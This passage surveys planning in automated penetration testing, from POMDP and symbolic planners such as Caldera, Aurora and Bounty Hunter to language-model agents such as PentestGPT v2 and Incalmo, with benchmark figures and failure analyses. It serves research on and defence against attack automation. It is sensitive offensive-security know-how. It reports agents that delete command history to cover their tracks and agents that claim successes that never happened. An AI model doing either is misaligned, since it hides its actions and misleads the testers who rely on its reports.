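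In such a model, a failed attack also gives the attacker information about the target. *POMDPs Make Better Hackers* (2013) gives an example with two exploits that a single protective setting would block. Taking over the machine is worth 100, and each attempt subtracts 10. At first the second exploit has about a 20% chance of working, so it is worth trying, with an expected value of $0.2 \times 100 - 10 = 10$. But if the attacker tries the first exploit and it fails, the protective setting is probably on. The second exploit's chance of working then falls to about 5% and its expected value to −5, so the best policy is to give up on that machine. A classical plan can't express this policy because it assumes that every action succeeds.

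Hoffmann also considers a simpler model that gives each exploit a fixed probability of success. If repeated attempts are treated as independent, an exploit with a 0.3 chance of success would work at least once in ten attempts about 97% of the time, whereas on a real machine without the weakness it would usually fail all ten times. Allowing only one attempt per target avoids this unrealistic result, but the model still doesn't update the chances of related exploits after one fails, although it should.

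The drawback of POMDPs is their size. Ten machines with five yes-or-no facts each have $2^{50}$ possible states, or about $1.1 \times 10^{15}$. A classical planner has the same possible states, but it can store each one it visits as fifty truth values. An exact belief needs a probability for every state, which would take about nine petabytes at eight bytes each. The solver must also find good actions for every belief that could arise, and there are infinitely many possible beliefs.

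Sarraute and colleagues reached this limit with eight machines. The smallest version of their model has $3^M$ states for $M$ machines, plus one for the end of the attack, so eight machines produced 6,562 states and a 71 MB file. The solver ran out of memory while reading the file. For attacks from one machine on a single target, it could handle as many as 50 exploits if the last test had been 10 or 20 days earlier.

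Sarraute and colleagues broke the network problem into smaller ones. Their program solves a separate POMDP for each target machine, then combines the solutions into attacks on subnetworks, on paths between subnetworks, and finally on the whole network. With about 100 machines and 100 exploits, it always finished in under 37 seconds. They also compared it with the full model on networks small enough to solve both ways, using 2,000 simulated attacks to estimate the quality of each policy. The program's policies were 1.96% worse on average and 14.1% worse in the worst case.

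The loss is small, but these networks had at most six machines, and the average loss rose with size, reaching 4.37% at six. It could be much larger at a hundred. The researchers also hadn't yet compared their method with Core Security's existing approach of scanning first and then planning, the comparison that mattered commercially. Schwartz and Kurniawati (2019) instead trained a policy by trial and error, and in *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning* they still described the answer as uncertain.

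### Replanning after every step

A POMDP requires a list of everything the attacker might observe. Miller, Alford and colleagues at MITRE argue in *Automated Adversary Emulation* (2018) that attackers often can't write such a list. An exploit either works or fails, so a planner can prepare for both outcomes. But a search for stored passwords may reveal accounts that the attacker didn't know existed. Miller and colleagues call this unbounded uncertainty.

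Miller and colleagues represent the attacker's incomplete knowledge by changing one part of the classical definition. At step $i$, the attacker has only a subset $F_i \subseteq P$ of the full set of facts $P$, containing those it knows could be true or false. Once the attacker discovers an account named "joe", for example, it knows that "joe is an administrator" could be true or false, but it may not know which. Earlier plans go out of date as $F_i$ grows, so Miller and colleagues conclude that the software should repeatedly look for the best next action instead of preparing a complete plan in advance.

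Caldera, MITRE's open-source system for adversary emulation, follows this approach. It updates its record of the network, finds the available actions, builds possible plans from them and scores each plan. It then carries out only the first action of the best plan, reads the result and starts again. If a plan consists of actions $a_1, \dots, a_n$ with rewards $R(a_i)$, its score is

$$\text{Score} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{R(a_i)}{i}$$

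An action worth 12 contributes only 4 points if it comes third. If all other actions were worth nothing, a plan with that action in third place would score lower than a plan that starts with an action worth 5. The formula therefore favours quick gains, although Miller and colleagues acknowledge that some real attackers wait until they control many machines before they act.

Caldera uses placeholders to plan steps that depend on something it has not yet discovered. An action that looks for other machines has the effect "a new machine exists", with the machine's details left blank. A model of the three-machine network could treat the password in the same way. The planner could then include searching machine 2 as a step that might make a login possible, and fill in whose password it was after the search. Wang and colleagues later used a language model to fill in such effects in CheckMate.

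Miller and colleagues first tried software that generated many possible versions of the unseen network, planned an attack on each, and chose the next action by a vote among the plans. In simulations, this did better than following a fixed sequence or always taking the most rewarding action available. But Caldera's records covered 15 main types of object, and at that level of detail the method required too much guesswork and computing time. The simpler version they put into Caldera tries all sequences of actions up to a fixed length, with a few shortcuts to avoid repetition. It can therefore miss a plan that exists if the goal takes more actions to reach. The search still becomes unmanageable as that length or the number of objects grows. The evidence that it works is thin. Miller and colleagues report that Caldera fully compromised lab networks they had set up, but say they ran no rigorous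 trials.

Caldera's most useful feature for research may be that users can replace its planner and leave everything else in place. A central server stores the library of actions and the facts discovered so far, and small programs on the target machines ("agents" in Caldera's terminology) carry out the actions. Two planners could therefore be tested with the same actions, executor and records, which would make it much easier to attribute differences in results to the planners.

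*Bounty Hunter* (Hackländer-Jansen, Uetz and Henze, 2025) describes Caldera's more recent Look Ahead Planner. Users assign rewards to certain actions, such as removing sensitive files, and the planner values every other action by the rewards it could lead to. Caldera normally starts after the attacker has gained control of a machine, so it leaves out the break-in.

### Building a larger library of actions

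All of these planners need someone to write down the preconditions and effects of each action. *From Sands to Mansions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that ChainReactor, the symbolic planner for privilege escalation, has only about 30 actions. That may be enough for a narrow task on one machine, but a full intrusion needs many more.

Wang, Li and colleagues used a language model to write a much larger library for their system, Aurora. In the 2026 version of the paper, OpenAI's o3 reads the documentation of five existing attack tools and chooses each action's preconditions and effects from a fixed vocabulary. If nothing in the vocabulary fits, Aurora leaves the action out. The resulting library has 5,555 actions. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, does the planning, so the language model never chooses a step in the attack.

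Two of the researchers checked a sample of 150 actions by hand. The model's preconditions exactly matched theirs for 93% of the actions, and its effects matched for 86%. Some errors came from dependencies within a particular tool that the vocabulary couldn't express. When the researchers gave the model the full vocabulary without detailed instructions, it got 58% of the actions wrong. If the 14% error rate for effects holds across the whole library, nearly 800 actions have flawed effects. A false effect could make the planner rely on something that never happened, while an omitted one may only make it miss a possible route.

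Aurora plans one stage of an attack at a time, because planning for a single final goal tends to produce a short attack, and planning for a long list of goals fails completely if any one of them is impossible. Its twelve stages roughly match ATT&CK's tactics, and the facts gained in one stage are added to the next stage's starting state. If an action fails when Aurora runs it, Aurora removes it and replans the stage, or skips the stage if no alternative exists. To imitate a particular group of attackers, Aurora gives higher rewards to actions that resemble those in a published report about the group. In a test on 50 reports, this raised the average number of matching techniques in an attack from 13.02 to 16.98.

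The researchers generated 250 attacks in this way and tested them in a network of 15 virtual machines. Aurora's attacks had higher success rates than ready-made attacks from Caldera, the tool PurpleSharp and MITRE's expert-written evaluations on all six objectives the researchers checked, which included keeping access and moving to another machine. Aurora's attacks averaged 55 steps. The steps were closely connected, with 99.4% using or affecting a file, process or other object that also appeared in another step, compared with 93.4% in MITRE's expert-written attacks and 54.6% in Caldera's.

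The comparison with Caldera probably provides little evidence about planning, because Wang, Li and colleagues treat Caldera as a system that runs hand-written sequences. They compare Aurora with 28 of those sequences and leave out the planners that Miller and colleagues and others built for Caldera. The comparison with MITRE's attacks is more informative, because experts wrote those attacks to be coherent. It suggests that explicit preconditions can keep a long attack coherent without an expert arranging every step.

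Aurora starts with the network's layout, operating systems, software and known vulnerabilities, so it doesn't have to discover them. Wang, Li and colleagues explicitly exclude planning with incomplete information, which suits Aurora's purpose of producing realistic attacks to test detection systems. They list incomplete knowledge and unpredictable effects among the problems to solve before using the same method for penetration testing.

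### Planning without a map of the network

Bounty Hunter, a planner that Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues built for Caldera, starts with much less information. Its planning problem has three parts: the current knowledge $K$, the actions $A$ and the goal actions. A successful action adds its effects to $K$, and other actions become available when $K$ contains their preconditions. Bounty Hunter values an action by its own reward plus the best sequence that could follow it:

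$$f(a,d) = r_a\, g^{d} + \max_{a'} f(a', d+1)$$

Here $d$ is the number of steps ahead, $g$ is a discount factor, and $a'$ ranges over actions that need something $a$ provides. By default, $g$ is 0.4, the goal has a reward of 1,000, and every other action has a reward of 1. In the three-machine example, logging in to machine 3 would be worth 1,000, searching machine 2 would be worth $1 + 0.4 \times 1000 = 401$, and taking over machine 2 would be worth about 161. Bounty Hunter always chooses the most valuable available action, so it would start with the takeover because the two higher-valued actions are not available yet.

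In the main experiment, the target was a Windows network with two workstations and a server that managed the network's accounts. Bounty Hunter was given a range of network addresses to scan and the goal of forging a credential that would give it control of the whole network. It had more than 1,700 actions to choose from. When one attempt to find a password failed, it switched to another action that provided the same information. It reached the goal in about 12.5 minutes. More than 80% of that time was spent running commands and waiting for Caldera's agents to report back, and choosing each action took about 15 seconds.

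This is evidence that a symbolic planner can work with little initial information, but the test was favourable in several ways. The library included 22 actions that the researchers had derived from a published emulation plan for the hacking group APT29, including the ones needed to reach the goal. Bounty Hunter had to find those among many irrelevant actions and connect them, but it never needed an action that wasn't in the library. For the break-in, it followed a short sequence that people had prepared instead of using its reward-driven planner. Antivirus software was switched off, as Caldera's standard agents require. Bounty Hunter also succeeded in two other scenarios, again with custom actions, but the paper doesn't compare it with another planner on the same network.

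Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues also wanted repeated exercises to differ, so that defenders couldn't simply memorise the attack. They let Bounty Hunter choose actions at random, with higher-valued actions more likely, and generated 1,000 sequences at each of two settings:

| Reward for the goal | Different sequences | Average length | Longest sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 999 | 15.58 actions | 57 actions |
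| 10,000 | 628 | 5.16 actions | 12 actions |

The number of different sequences makes the attacks look more varied than they were. Reaching the goal took four main actions. One had an alternative version, and two could be done in either order, so there were just four distinct shortest routes. Most of the variety came from actions that had nothing to do with the goal. These may still make an exercise harder for defenders, but they don't reveal additional ways to attack the network.

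## Language models as planners and how they fail

A language model can plan an attack without a library of formally described actions, and it can respond to discoveries that nobody described beforehand. It therefore avoids the main weakness of symbolic planners. But no program checks whether a proposed step is possible, and the plan exists only as text that the model may later overlook. Developers have therefore tried several ways of storing the plan separately.

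### Ways of storing a plan

The best-known plan stores come from systems of 2024 and early 2025, designed for models that could read much less text at once than current ones. The original PentestGPT keeps a tree of tasks, written as text. *APT-Agent* (2026) describes the tree as breaking a penetration test into subtasks, with separate modules for reasoning, writing commands and condensing output. In the three-machine network described earlier, a branch for machine 2 might contain the task "take over the machine" and, beneath it, "search for passwords". After each result, the model updates the tree and chooses the next task from it.

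AutoAttacker keeps a short summary of the situation instead, and looks up records of earlier tasks when it writes commands. In VulnBot, the model converts its plan into a graph of tasks. A graph can show that one task depends on several others, which is awkward to express in a tree. AutoPT uses a finite state machine, a fixed set of phases with rules for which can follow which. The model still chooses the actions, but the software controls when it can change phase. The simplest store is a to-do list that the model writes and ticks off, as general-purpose coding agents often do. Wang and colleagues explain that such a list helps keep the model on task.

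Except for AutoPT's phases, these stores are only as accurate as the model that maintains them. If the model records in its tree or list that it found a password when the search failed, later steps will rely on that mistake. A classical planner can also receive a false fact from its perceptor, but it will never choose to log in when its records contain no password, as a language model can.

The earliest systems relied on a person to do much of the remembering. *AWE* (2026), which introduces a system for testing web applications, notes that PentestGPT's users maintained the memory, checked the results and ran the tools. Many later systems automated this work but kept no lasting record of, for example, whether they were logged in or which inputs they had already tried.

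### How much the stores help newer models

In February 2026, Deng and colleagues published a comparison of five existing systems: PentestGPT, AutoPT, PentestAgent, VulnBot and Cochise, which specialises in Active Directory networks. They ran each with GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 on XBOW, GOAD and a set of 13 practice machines that PentestGPT's developers had assembled. They later tested all of these systems except Cochise with newer models. For those four systems, the best of three trials gave these results:

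| Model | XBOW tasks solved, worst to best system | Practice machines captured (of 13), worst to best system | GOAD machines captured, four systems combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27–39% | 4–6 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-5 | 40–49% | 7–8 | 4 of 20 |
| GPT-5.2, extended reasoning | 50–61% | 7–9 | 6 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, extended reasoning | 51–60% | 7–9 | 7 of 20 |

Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 raised the four systems' average XBOW score by 12 percentage points, as large as the gap between the worst and best systems with GPT-4o. Deng and colleagues conclude that differences between systems shrink as models improve, because many design features only compensate for the weaknesses of older models. For example, PentestGPT's summaries matter less once a model can read the full record.

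The convergence is weaker than reported. The reported gap, measured relative to the worst system's score, falls from 44% to 22.5%, but in percentage points it falls only from 12 to 9, and with the newest models it is still between 9 and 11. On the practice machines, the systems reportedly converged from capturing 4–6 machines with GPT-4o to 7–8 with GPT-5, but this leaves out Cochise, which captured four with every model. With Cochise included, the gap grows from two machines to four. A specialised system can evidently prevent a better model from improving the result.

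A more direct test of the plan stores is to compare the four systems with a plain agent that has no separate plan. Deng and colleagues ran such an agent as the starting point for another experiment. It had access to a shell, the text interface for giving a computer commands, and it dropped the oldest text from its context as it went. All of these results use GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning:

| System | Plan store | XBOW | Practice machines (of 13) | GOAD machines (of 5) |
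|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | None | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| PentestGPT | Task tree | 53% | 8 | 1 |
| AutoPT | State machine | 50% | 7 | 1 |
| VulnBot | Task graph | 56% | 9 | 2 |
| PentestAgent | Lookup of known vulnerabilities and exploits | 61% | 9 | 2 |

XBOW scores varied by two or three points between trials and the practice-machine counts by about one, so the task tree, state machine and task graph made no clear difference. PentestAgent did better on XBOW, though its advantage could come from finding exploits rather than planning. The systems also used different tools, so poor tools could have hidden the benefit of a useful plan store. Still, these results give little reason to keep any of the 2024 designs for its plan store.

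*Hackers or Hallucinators?*, published in April 2026, found something similar in a larger comparison. The researchers ran 13 open-source systems, all using DeepSeek v3.2, on tasks selected from XBOW, and more than 15 people spent four months reading over 1,500 logs. The researchers also ran two general-purpose coding agents, Kimi CLI and Claude Code, with only a short prompt, and these scored 72 and 69, better than most of the specialised systems. Three of the top six systems on easy and medium tasks used a single agent, although many others divided the work among several.

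Extra components sometimes hurt performance. Of six systems with a database of security knowledge, three improved significantly when the researchers removed it, and one rose from 42 to 57. In the logs, the database often returned material about the wrong kind of target, which led the agent to pursue the wrong attack. However, most XBOW tasks take only a few steps, so a plan store is of little use there. In the same study, explicit memory helped agents combine several vulnerabilities, which requires keeping an early finding available for a later step.

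### Two kinds of failure

The 200 failed runs that Deng and colleagues analysed included 40 from each of the five systems. Two researchers classified the runs independently and resolved their disagreements. They recorded a capability gap if the agent described the right attack but couldn't carry it out, for example because it wrote the command incorrectly. They recorded a planning or state failure if the agent had already used suitable tools successfully in the same run but lost its way. "State" means what the agent knows about the target and what it controls.

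| Failure | Share of the 200 runs |
|---|---|
| **Capability gaps** | **42%** |
| Missing tool or incorrect command | 26% |
| Misread output or missing knowledge | 16% |
| **Planning or state failures** | **58%** |
| Forgetting an earlier finding | 18% |
| Committing to one path too early | 16% |
| Poor balance between surveying and attacking | 12% |
| Completing stages without connecting them | 12% |

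In a typical case of forgetting, an agent found a password while surveying the network but no longer had it when it needed to log in. In the third planning failure, the agent usually kept collecting information without ever acting on it.

Some direct evidence for the first category comes from PentestGPT, whose XBOW score with GPT-4o rose from 27% to 38% when the researchers gave it the tool documentation it lacked.

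The overall split depends heavily on which tests the failed runs came from. Capability gaps caused 68% of the failures on XBOW but only 42% of those in the whole sample, so XBOW can have supplied at most about 62% of the sample, although it has far more tasks than the other two tests combined. If the failed runs had been sampled in proportion to each test's number of tasks, capability gaps would probably have caused most of the failures. The 58% figure therefore can't be applied to penetration testing in general.

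Deng and colleagues argue that the planning failures all happen because an agent can't tell how difficult a path is while working on it. If it doesn't know whether a path needs 3 more steps or 30, it can't decide sensibly whether to continue. This is a good explanation for committing too early or surveying for too long, but it fits forgetting less well, because an agent that judges difficulty well can still forget a password. Deng and colleagues connect forgetting to difficulty by counting a nearly full context as one sign of difficulty.

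### PentestGPT v2 and its difficulty estimates

Deng and colleagues built PentestGPT v2 to address both kinds of failure. It is a single agent with documented interfaces for 38 security tools, a new search method and a separate memory. It still uses a tree, but software stores and updates the tree outside the model's text. For each branch, the software calculates a difficulty score:

$$D = 0.3H + 0.3(1-E) + 0.2C + 0.2(1-S)$$

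All four quantities range from 0 to 1. $H$ is the estimated number of steps remaining, scaled so that the longest active branch gets 1 and the shortest gets 0. $E$ is the average strength of the evidence along the branch, from 0.3 for a guess to 1 for something confirmed, such as a password that works. $C$ is the share of the context window already in use, and $S$ is the success rate of earlier attempts on the branch.

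Suppose a branch has $H = 0.5$, $E = 0.8$, $C = 0.2$ and $S = 0.5$. Its difficulty is $0.15 + 0.06 + 0.04 + 0.10 = 0.35$. If several attempts then fail, $S$ might fall to 0.2 and $H$ rise to 1, raising the difficulty to 0.56. The system gathers more information when the difficulty is high and attempts an attack when it is low. For values in between, the language model chooses which to do. The system abandons a branch that still looks very difficult after several attempts, but can return to it after finding a relevant password elsewhere.

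The number of remaining steps is the least reliable input, because the model has to estimate it. In a pilot study with GPT-4o, the estimates were off by 4.2 steps on average. The model was much better at ranking branches from shortest to longest, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.71 with the true one. The formula therefore uses only relative distances.

The separate memory is a database of machines, services, passwords, open sessions and vulnerabilities. The model receives only the entries relevant to its current branch, along with short summaries of the others. A password found early therefore stays available no matter how long the run gets.

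With GPT-5.2 and with Claude Opus 4.5, both using extended reasoning, PentestGPT v2 captured 12 of the 13 practice machines and four of the five GOAD machines. The best existing systems in the same comparison captured nine and two. It captured the same four GOAD machines in all three trials, so the result there was not just one lucky run. Because the existing systems kept their original tools, this comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from planning. A second experiment added the components one at a time, using GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning:

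| Configuration | XBOW | Practice machines (of 13) | GOAD machines (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| With documented tools | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| With tree search and difficulty scores | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| With separate memory | 85% | 12 | 4 |

Search and memory each added one machine on GOAD, where better tools alone added nothing. This supports the idea that long attacks need more than good tools, although the evidence is only two machines in a single network. On XBOW, better tools added 14 points, and search and memory together added 17. These results fit the two failure types less neatly, because better tools should have produced most of the improvement if tools were the main problem there. GPT-5.2 may already have been making fewer tool errors than the older models in the failure analysis, or the two kinds of failure may be harder to separate than the classification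 suggests.

The experiment added tree search and difficulty scores in one step, so it can't show what the scores contributed. A smaller test on 30 practice runs with GPT-4o gives a better indication. When the researchers removed difficulty from the formula that selects the next branch, the share of subtasks completed fell from 73.8% to 68.4%. This modest drop probably overstates the effect, because the researchers had used the same runs to choose how much weight to give difficulty.

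PentestGPT v2 also explored more branches on the practice machines than the original PentestGPT, an average of 7.8 compared with 3.2, and spent 5.1 steps on a path before switching instead of 12.4. On one machine, the original system obtained scrambled passwords and tried to crack them 47 times without success. The format of one password suggested another way in, which the system never explored. After repeated failures, the new version searched for alternatives, and its knowledge base supplied the relevant documentation.

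The same tendency to abandon paths early caused PentestGPT v2's one failure on the practice machines, where the target used an undocumented communication protocol and the system stopped after three attempts. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty score can't distinguish a hard but solvable problem from one that needs a new idea, because repeated failure looks the same in both cases. The system showed a similar limit in the live competition described earlier, completing all eight easy and medium machines and two of the three hard ones, but neither of the two in the top difficulty class.

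### Whether better models remove planning failures

Deng and colleagues describe the root cause of planning failures as "largely invariant to the underlying LLM". They argue that a better model won't remove the problem, because long attacks always require an agent to keep track of what it knows and judge which paths are worth pursuing. They recommend solving it in the software around the model.

Their results only partly support this claim. The 200 failed runs are not broken down by model, so there is no direct evidence that newer models fail in the same way. On GOAD, where planning and state failures dominate, the four existing systems each attempted five machines. Together they captured 0 of 20 with GPT-4o and 7 of 20 with Opus 4.5, so better models must have overcome some of these failures without any new planning software. But no system captured more than two of its five machines, so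 many failures remained.

Extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering, added one GOAD machine in five of the 12 combinations of an existing system and a newer model, and none in the other seven. It didn't consistently reduce PentestGPT v2's advantage either. With GPT-5.2, PentestGPT v2 led PentestAgent by 24 points on XBOW both with and without extended reasoning. This is probably the best evidence that stronger reasoning doesn't replace good planning software, although PentestGPT v2 also had better tools.

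The evidence on forgetting is older. In one experiment, Deng and colleagues gave three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) 50 short instructions after varying amounts of realistic material from earlier in an attack. Accuracy was 94% when the material filled 40% of the context window, but fell to 78% at 60% and 61% at 80%. The researchers consider limited context capacity a problem that improves with better models, but treat the need for separate memory as permanent. The experiment can't test either claim because it includes no newer models.

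Long attacks are hard to plan, but that doesn't show that the planning ability has to come from separate software. Deng and colleagues say that human testers judge difficulty by intuition developed through experience. If people can learn to do this without a formula, a model might too.

The results support the narrower claim that models available at the end of 2025 still made many planning errors in these systems, and that separate search and memory reduced them. It is not yet known whether the same software would help the models of late 2026 as much. Deng and colleagues argue that the older systems' advantage shrank as models improved, and by that reasoning the test would be whether this software's advantage shrinks too. Their comparison covers too short a span of models to tell, because they report no results for PentestGPT v2 with GPT-4o on their three main tests.

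### What agents did with only a shell

Singer and colleagues examined failures in larger networks, using ten from MHBench. The most successful existing system they tested, ExpertPromptShell, was a plain agent that wrote shell commands and used a prompt that an expert at a leading model provider had helped to write. The agent stole data in only two of the ten networks, the one inspired by Equifax and one in which each machine stored a password for another. The researchers analysed in detail the logs from its runs on these two networks with Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying models.

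For each network, they wrote a reference solution that listed the necessary tasks and a correct way to do each one, then compared the agent's commands with it. Depending on the model and network, 47–90% of the agent's tasks were irrelevant to the attack, and the agent carried out 6–41% of the relevant ones incorrectly. At most about half of its tasks would have been both relevant and correct if the best figures occurred together, and about 6% if the worst did.

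Irrelevant tasks included guessing passwords for remote logins and attacking services that had no exploitable weakness. CAI and PentestGPT had similar problems. CAI took nine commands to find the external web servers, but then ran three unrelated exploits and stopped without looking for a vulnerability in the servers. PentestGPT never ran more than six commands. It sometimes tried to "cover its tracks" by deleting the command history on the attacker's own machine.

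The share of irrelevant tasks probably overstates how much effort the agent wasted. The researchers counted a task as irrelevant if its command and target machine appeared nowhere in the reference solution, although they checked by hand for alternative solutions. People who already knew the way through the network wrote that solution. An attacker without this knowledge, even a skilled human team, has to try some services that turn out to be secure. The study has no human comparison, so we can't tell how much of the 47–90% was poor planning and how much was ordinary exploration. Caldera, the symbolic system, also took irrelevant actions, frequently attacking its own starting machine.

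Incorrect commands are easier to interpret. In a long attack, one mistake can prevent an agent from discovering any of the later steps. If an agent fails to take over a vulnerable server because it writes the exploit incorrectly, it will never see the passwords stored there and may conclude that the server is secure. ExpertPromptShell's results reflect this. Across the ten networks, it completed only 1–30% of the tasks in the reference solutions.

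Singer and colleagues also found that the agent had only fragile control over the machines it captured. With Sonnet 4, it often repeated the original exploit each time it wanted to run a command, instead of setting up a stable connection. An exploit that worked once can fail the next time, and the risk grows with every machine in the chain. The agent also used direct remote connections, which were good enough for the simple chain of machines, but firewalls blocked them in other networks. This failure fits neither of Deng and colleagues' categories well. The agent had the right idea and its commands worked at first, but it chose a method that couldn't support the rest of the attack.

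The last problem was a cluttered context. In one run, the agent executed 108 commands and accumulated about 54,000 tokens of text. A single command returned more than 30,000 characters of file names, nearly a fifth of the total. Singer and colleagues think such clutter probably makes it hard for the model to maintain an overall plan, but they didn't test this separately. Sonnet 4 could read far more than 54,000 tokens, so the agent hadn't run out of space. If the amount of text caused the failure, it did so by making important facts harder to find.

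### Claude Code's shifting plans

General-purpose coding agents are a better test of how far language-model planning has come, because they already manage long tasks in ordinary software work. In tests that Wang and colleagues published in December 2025, the strongest existing system, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, detected when a command had stalled, stopped it and tried something else. It could also start a second task while the first was running, and drop the first if the second was more productive. Codex with o4-mini and Gemini Code Assist with Gemini 2.5 Pro could repeat one command for long periods, and they kept stopping to ask for human input despite instructions not to.

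Claude Code's plans were still inconsistent. After identifying a vulnerable application, it might search one exploit collection, switch abruptly to another, download a promising program, and then abandon it to write a new one for a different target. Even its routine scans of a machine's network ports (the numbered channels through which services communicate) varied: it checked all of them in one session, the thousand most common in another, and a list of its own in a third. A defender who repeated a test after fixing a problem would have trouble interpreting the second result, since a weakness could be missing from the report only because the agent didn't look for it.

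The agent also skipped reasoning steps. A careful tester who finds a web application would identify its version, list the vulnerabilities that affect it and choose the most promising. Claude Code sometimes wrote an exploit from memory as soon as it found the application. This saved time when the guess was right but made invented details more likely. The agent also missed indirect clues. For example, some web addresses have a pattern typical of Drupal, a common system for managing websites. An experienced tester would immediately consider Drupal's known weaknesses, but Wang and colleagues report that language models often fail to make this connection.

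Claude Code also tended to neglect specialised tools. It often wrote its own code to examine web applications, although thousands of ready-made checks would have been faster and more thorough. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because these tools appear less often in the model's training data. Deng and colleagues' result with documented tools is consistent with this explanation, but missing documentation could produce the same behaviour.

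These observations come from reading the agent's logs, and Wang and colleagues give no counts, so it isn't clear how often each problem occurred or how many failures it caused. The observations do suggest that planning can fail in opposite ways. The original PentestGPT stayed on unproductive paths for too long, while Claude Code often left a path before finishing it. Deng and colleagues' explanation covers both problems, since an agent that can't judge how promising a path is may stay on it too long or leave it too early. But a single count of "planning failures" wouldn't distinguish between the two.

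### Failures that recur

The most consistent problem is that agents lose facts between stages. This was the largest planning or state failure in Deng and colleagues' sample, and *Hackers or Hallucinators?* identifies memory management as a key influence on performance. On a task that required combining several vulnerabilities, 83.3% of the runs it examined stalled before completing the chain. In some runs the agent missed one of the vulnerabilities, and in others it found them but couldn't combine them.

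*AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (Markovic, 2026) describes a review that reaches the same conclusion from a much wider set of sources. Five researchers at California State University, San Bernardino, examined 111 experimental studies from 2025 and 2026 and found that agents can often handle individual stages of an attack but lose track of machines, identities, passwords, sessions and routes between them. The researchers attribute most failures in lateral movement to the agents' outdated picture of the network. For example, an agent may try a password that no longer works or a route that no longer exists.

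Even with a larger context window, an agent can remember a password perfectly and still fail because someone has changed it or because the agent recorded it under the wrong machine. According to Markovic, the reviewers want agents to record where each password came from, who owns it, which target they may try it on and when it expires. Some of this also concerns authorisation, because finding a password during a test doesn't automatically give the tester permission to use it everywhere.

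The review draws on some of the same work as the earlier findings, including Yang and colleagues' result that a complete pipeline succeeded in 31% of runs and Singer and colleagues' results on MHBench. It therefore does not independently confirm all of those findings, but its breadth makes it less likely that the problem is limited to a few systems or test networks.

Agents also repeatedly make execution errors, even when they know what to do. On a task with a publicly known vulnerability, *Hackers or Hallucinators?* found that about 57% of runs identified the right vulnerability but failed to produce a working exploit. Singer and colleagues saw the same problem in their shell agents. Better planning alone can't fix these errors, and an agent that misjudges why an exploit failed may then make a worse plan.

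Agents also mistake failed attacks for successful ones. In the same April 2026 comparison, 8 of the 13 specialised systems reported an incorrect flag on at least one task, sometimes because they misread ordinary encoded text as the hidden answer. Replacing DeepSeek with Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2 didn't eliminate the problem. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* calls it a structural limitation of current systems, but testing two more models only shows that the errors weren't specific to DeepSeek. In a real test, the same mistake could make an agent stop early and report a compromise that never happened.

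The 111-study review found that agents often accept plausible output as proof that an action worked and pass the error on to other tools and agents. Markovic reports that the reviewers advise developers not to let a model judge the success of its own actions. *Agentic Security* (2026), which draws on its developers' experience with their own testing platform, explains when a second check helps. Suppose 10% of an agent's attempts succeed, and a checker approves 90% of the successes and 20% of the failures. Only a third of the approved attempts are real successes. If a second checker has the same error rates but makes its mistakes independently, about 69% of the attempts that both approve are real successes. If it makes exactly the same mistakes, the figure remains one third. Asking the same model to check its own work again may therefore help very little.

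## Incalmo: planning in tasks instead of commands

Singer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built Incalmo in 2025 to try to avoid the shell agents' failures by changing what the language model has to write. They argue that expert red teams plan in tasks rather than commands, deciding to take over a particular server, for example, and then using established tools to do it. In Incalmo, a language model chooses the tasks, and prewritten software does most of the remaining work.

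### Five tasks and three services

The model chooses among five tasks, which roughly follow the stages of an intrusion:

| Task | What the prewritten software does |
|---|---|
| Scan | Looks for machines and vulnerable services on a network |
| Move laterally | Matches a machine's known weaknesses to a library of exploits and runs one that fits |
| Escalate privileges | Does the same for weaknesses that give more rights on a captured machine |
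| Find information | Searches a captured machine for passwords and valuable data |
| Exfiltrate data | Works out a route back to the attacker and copies the data along it |

Singer and colleagues call the programs that carry out these tasks "agents", but in the standard version they all follow fixed procedures and contain no language model.

The model writes its plan as a short Python program that can request tasks or information. Because the program can contain loops, the model can order a scan of every known network, or the theft of data from every captured machine, in one reply. Plans for long attacks are therefore much shorter. According to an appendix to the paper, a complete attack on the Equifax-inspired network takes 246 steps, presumably because the same few actions recur for each of its 48 databases. A shell agent could also write a loop, but it would have to get every command inside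 it right, whereas a model using Incalmo needs only the names of two or three tasks.

Three services support the model and the task software. The environment-state service is a database of machines, services and other discoveries. Programs read the output of each task and update the database, so the service does the job of a perceptor. The model sees an entry only when it queries the database for it. The attack-graph service searches this database for possible routes to a target. It works from whatever the attacker has discovered so far, whereas older attack-graph tools usually assume complete knowledge of the network. It tries every candidate path, which Singer and colleagues found fast enough for networks of a few hundred machines. A command-and-control service keeps a stable connection to each captured machine, so running another command doesn't require repeating the exploit.

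The language model therefore does only part of the planning in Incalmo. It decides which machine to attack next and when to stop. The lateral-movement software queries the attack-graph service for a path and selects the exploit, and the exfiltration software finds a route out of the network.

One run on the Equifax-inspired network shows how the parts work together. The model, Sonnet 4, received a description of the available tasks, the goal and a range of external addresses. It ordered a scan, which found two vulnerable web servers, and had the software take over one of them. That server was a dead end, so the model chose the other, ordered a search of it, and got back passwords for the databases. It then ordered the software to take over the databases and extract their data, which the software copied to the attacker's machine through a web server. The model had to respond to the dead end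 and the passwords, but it never wrote an exploit or worked out how to get data past the network's internal boundaries.

### Caldera and the first comparison

Before testing Incalmo, Singer and colleagues ran existing systems on the ten MHBench networks they had designed by hand. The language-model systems were PentestGPT, CAI, ExpertPromptShell and an agent from the CyberSecEval 3 test suite. They tried ExpertPromptShell and the CyberSecEval agent with Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They couldn't include GPT-5 or OpenAI's reasoning models because a safeguard in OpenAI's public interface stopped those models from carrying out attacks. Of the four language-model systems, only ExpertPromptShell captured anything, and it did so in the two networks discussed earlier.

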